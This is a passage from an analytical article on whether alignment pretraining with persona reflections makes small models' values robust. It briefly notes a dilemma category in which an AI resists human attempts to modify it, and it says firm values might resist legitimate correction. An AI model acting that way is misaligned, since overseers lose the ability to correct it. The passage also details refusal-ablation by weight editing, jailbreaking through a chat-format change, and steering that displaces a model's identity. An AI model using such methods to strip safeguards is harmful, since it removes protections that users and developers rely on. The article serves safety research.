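| Fewer risky choices, than standard | about 2 | about 18 |
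| Fewer risky choices, than late | about 4 | about 19 |

Late reflections therefore did not help with the dilemmas, but they worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks. This suggests that refusal benefits more from recent training than values do.

The growth with scale is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only two model sizes, which differ in training data as well as parameters. The confidence intervals also omit variation between training runs, so a second run could give a noticeably different gap.

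The standard model did best in one category of dilemma, in which an AI actively resists human attempts to modify it. This is one result on one benchmark, but it matters for this kind of training because a model with firmly held values might also resist legitimate attempts to correct them.

Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the standard model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be chance. Post-training seems to have connected the assistant to the persona from the reflections, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they post-trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, the early model lost its special advantage on the dilemmas.

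They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five such tests, while the standard model never did. The early model must have learned this in pretraining, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

### Removing refusal from these models

Minder and colleagues then computed a refusal direction r for each post-trained model, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They removed it from the weights, which makes the edit permanent. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes:

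W → W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW gives what the matrix would write along r, and the subtraction cancels it, so nothing along r enters the residual stream at any layer. The researchers tested each candidate direction from the middle and later layers on 12 harmful and 12 harmless prompts, and kept the one that best combined successful jailbreaks with coherent answers to the harmless prompts.

In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the model's chat format with plain text. They put five short exchanges about facts, such as the capital of France, before the actual question.

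Both interventions broke refusals in all five models, with the largest drops in the models trained with reflections. The change of format had little effect on the models' values, but the weight edit made their answers less aligned. The two models with early reflections still gave the most aligned answers on both benchmarks under either intervention, and kept most of their lead. Scores on general abilities changed by at most 3 percentage points.

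Changing the format was enough to break refusals, which suggests they depended heavily on surface features of the prompt. The sample exchanges may also have helped break them, since they show an assistant that answers everything it is asked.

In an earlier post with the same title, about the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Minder, Jiao and colleagues suggested that the reflections concentrate safety into one clean direction, which makes it easy to find and remove. A simpler explanation is that these models started with lower attack success rates, so the rates had more room to rise. If an edit raises every model's rate to 80%, a model that began at 10% rises by 70 points, while one that began at 30% rises by only 50. Showing that reflections make refusal more fragile would require comparing models with equal starting rates.

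Other kinds of pretraining data may protect refusal better. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compares 20 models before and after ablation, with 100 prompts each. According to a summary by Papernotes, models with only refusal training were highly vulnerable, while those also pretrained on filtered, rewritten and tagged text were much less so.

### Do values lie deeper than refusals?

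Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals and are harder to remove. Their best evidence for a difference comes from an experiment that used no ablation. They varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. Raising the share from 0% to 5% sharply reduced successful jailbreaks, but the value scores changed little at any share. In these models, refusal depends mainly on post-training and values mainly on pretraining, much as in OLMo-3.

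The ablation is weaker evidence for depth, because the researchers chose the direction for its effect on refusals and did not try to remove the values. General abilities survived the same edit, and a disposition can survive an edit only because it targeted something else. A fairer test would compute a direction from answers that follow the constitution and answers that violate it, remove that direction, and check whether the early model's values survive better than the standard model's.

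Staying ahead is also compatible with a large loss. If the early model fell from 67% to 57% on the constitution questions and the standard model from 55% to 45%, the lead would still be 12 points, but the early model's values would have been no more robust than the standard model's. The useful quantity is the difference between the two losses:

extra protection = (standard model's loss) − (early model's loss)

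In this invented case it is zero.

The researchers also measured values carefully. When asked to answer with a letter, these small models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues cancelled this bias by presenting each constitution question in four rotated orders, reading the probability the model gave to each letter, and adding up each option's log-probabilities across the four orders.

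The test can detect a preference too weak to decide what the model writes. Suppose there are two options, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's score while being the better action adds 0.2. Summed over both orders, the better action scores 3.2 + 0.2 = 3.4 and the worse one scores 3 + 0 = 3, so the model counts as aligned. Yet in each order separately, the model would have answered with whichever option was listed first.

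For most of the jailbreak tests, by contrast, the researchers sampled five written answers and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. This was a stricter test than the one for values, which only had to shift the probabilities, and that could account for some of the apparent difference in depth. Minder and colleagues say they used probabilities because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. Larger models would allow researchers to test both dispositions in written answers.

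For now, the experiment supports only the claim that early training can give a small model value preferences that an edit aimed at refusal doesn't erase.

### Further training, and what 5% of old data can do

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a trained character. Minder and colleagues trained all five models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, which had no harmful purpose. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it. Value scores also fell in every model, although the two with early reflections still scored higher than the other three.

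Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, an extra 5%, kept the success rate near 2% and brought the value scores back up. This safeguard needs little extra data and suits a company that adapts its own model. It doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the safety training, because they would leave the old examples out. The old examples were also part of the same training run, so the result shows that they can prevent the loss but not that they can repair it afterwards.

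Reinforcement learning could be a harder test. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, and they cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training may teach models more that they didn't learn in pretraining, which would reduce the influence of the pretrained characters. One commenter on their post predicts that the assistant will keep its values in name while words like "honest" gradually come to mean something more convenient.

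Early training could also preserve mistakes. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the possibility that a badly designed corpus would produce paranoid personas that later training could not easily remove. The author concedes that the evidence for this is weak. But if early training makes values harder to remove, that should include bad values.

### Training a name

None of these tests included questions about the model's identity, although the training data would make that possible. About 10% of the reflections contain a fact about the persona, such as its name or its laboratory, and some post-training answers also give its name as Cato. Minder and colleagues planned to test how the models had absorbed these facts but dropped the plan. The facts remain in the data they released. The early model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and the standard model only in post-training.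 Steering both models away from the assistant and asking for their names would show directly whether an identity learned early is harder to displace.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes explicit identity training in a much larger model, which has open weights and 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any token. Reflection ranks the behaviours it wants in three tiers. Safety and the model's core identity as an AI assistant are "invariants", which no system prompt or user message should override. Accuracy and instruction-following come second, and helpfulness comes third, as a default that instructions can change. Reflection says it protects identity because departures from the assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour, as Lu and colleagues found.

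Reflection first fine-tuned the model on handwritten and synthetic examples in which it identifies itself as Beam. Half used Beam's own system prompt and half used a generic one, which should make the model's use of the name less dependent on the prompt. These examples were 0.48% of the conversations in that stage and about 0.01% of the tokens. Reflection then used reinforcement learning on ordinary questions about the model's identity and adversarial ones meant to change it. A judge model scored the answers because a simple search for the name would also match "I am not Beam".

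The same report offers an equation that helps explain the adversarial questions. Let π be the share of sampled answers that show a behaviour, g its reward advantage over the alternatives (in standard deviations), and c a constant of the training set-up. Then:

change in the behaviour's log-odds per step ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π)

At π = 0.5 the last factor, π(1 − π), is 0.25. At π = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so training strengthens the behaviour about 25 times more slowly. Once a model names itself correctly on nearly every easy question, further training on those questions has almost no effect. Questions it still gets wrong keep π lower and the training signal stronger. Reflection fitted the constant on a single run, and a related equation then predicted the reward gains in 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), though it was not specific to identity.

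The adversarial training that Reflection describes uses messages and no steering. It may make Beam harder to talk out of its identity, but steering works without persuasion. Qwen kept its name when a prompt assigned it a job, but lost it once Lu and colleagues added the steering vector. Beam's weights are public, so outside researchers can run the same "Who are you?" test on it.

### Training with the steering switched on

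The most direct preparation for steering would be to steer during training. If δ is a vector added to the activations and ε a limit on its length, the developer would look for weights that minimise:

average over prompts of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(desired answer, given h + δ) ]

The method is adversarial training applied to activations instead of text. For each prompt, the inner step searches within the limit for the vector that makes the desired answer, such as the model's real name, least likely. The outer step then changes the weights so that the answer stays likely despite that vector.

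Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report steering vectors, but not to withstand them. Those models missed most vectors unlike the ones in training, so a model trained to keep its name under one family of vectors could well lose it under another. If training a model to withstand vectors did generalise widely, it might also weaken the developer's own interventions, including the Assistant cap.

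Character training through post-training data includes no such step. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* points out that the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 was an input to training, not a description of how the trained model would behave, so researchers have to measure how firmly a written character holds.

Steering provides a baseline for that measurement. If a developer creates a trait by adding a vector αv to the activation h at some layer, an opponent can remove it exactly by subtracting αv at the same layer, because (h + αv) − αv = h. Now suppose that training creates the trait and shifts the average activation by αv. If subtracting αv removes the trait, the training protected it no better than a steering vector would have. If the trait remains and the text is still coherent, the training built in something that this subtraction can't undo.
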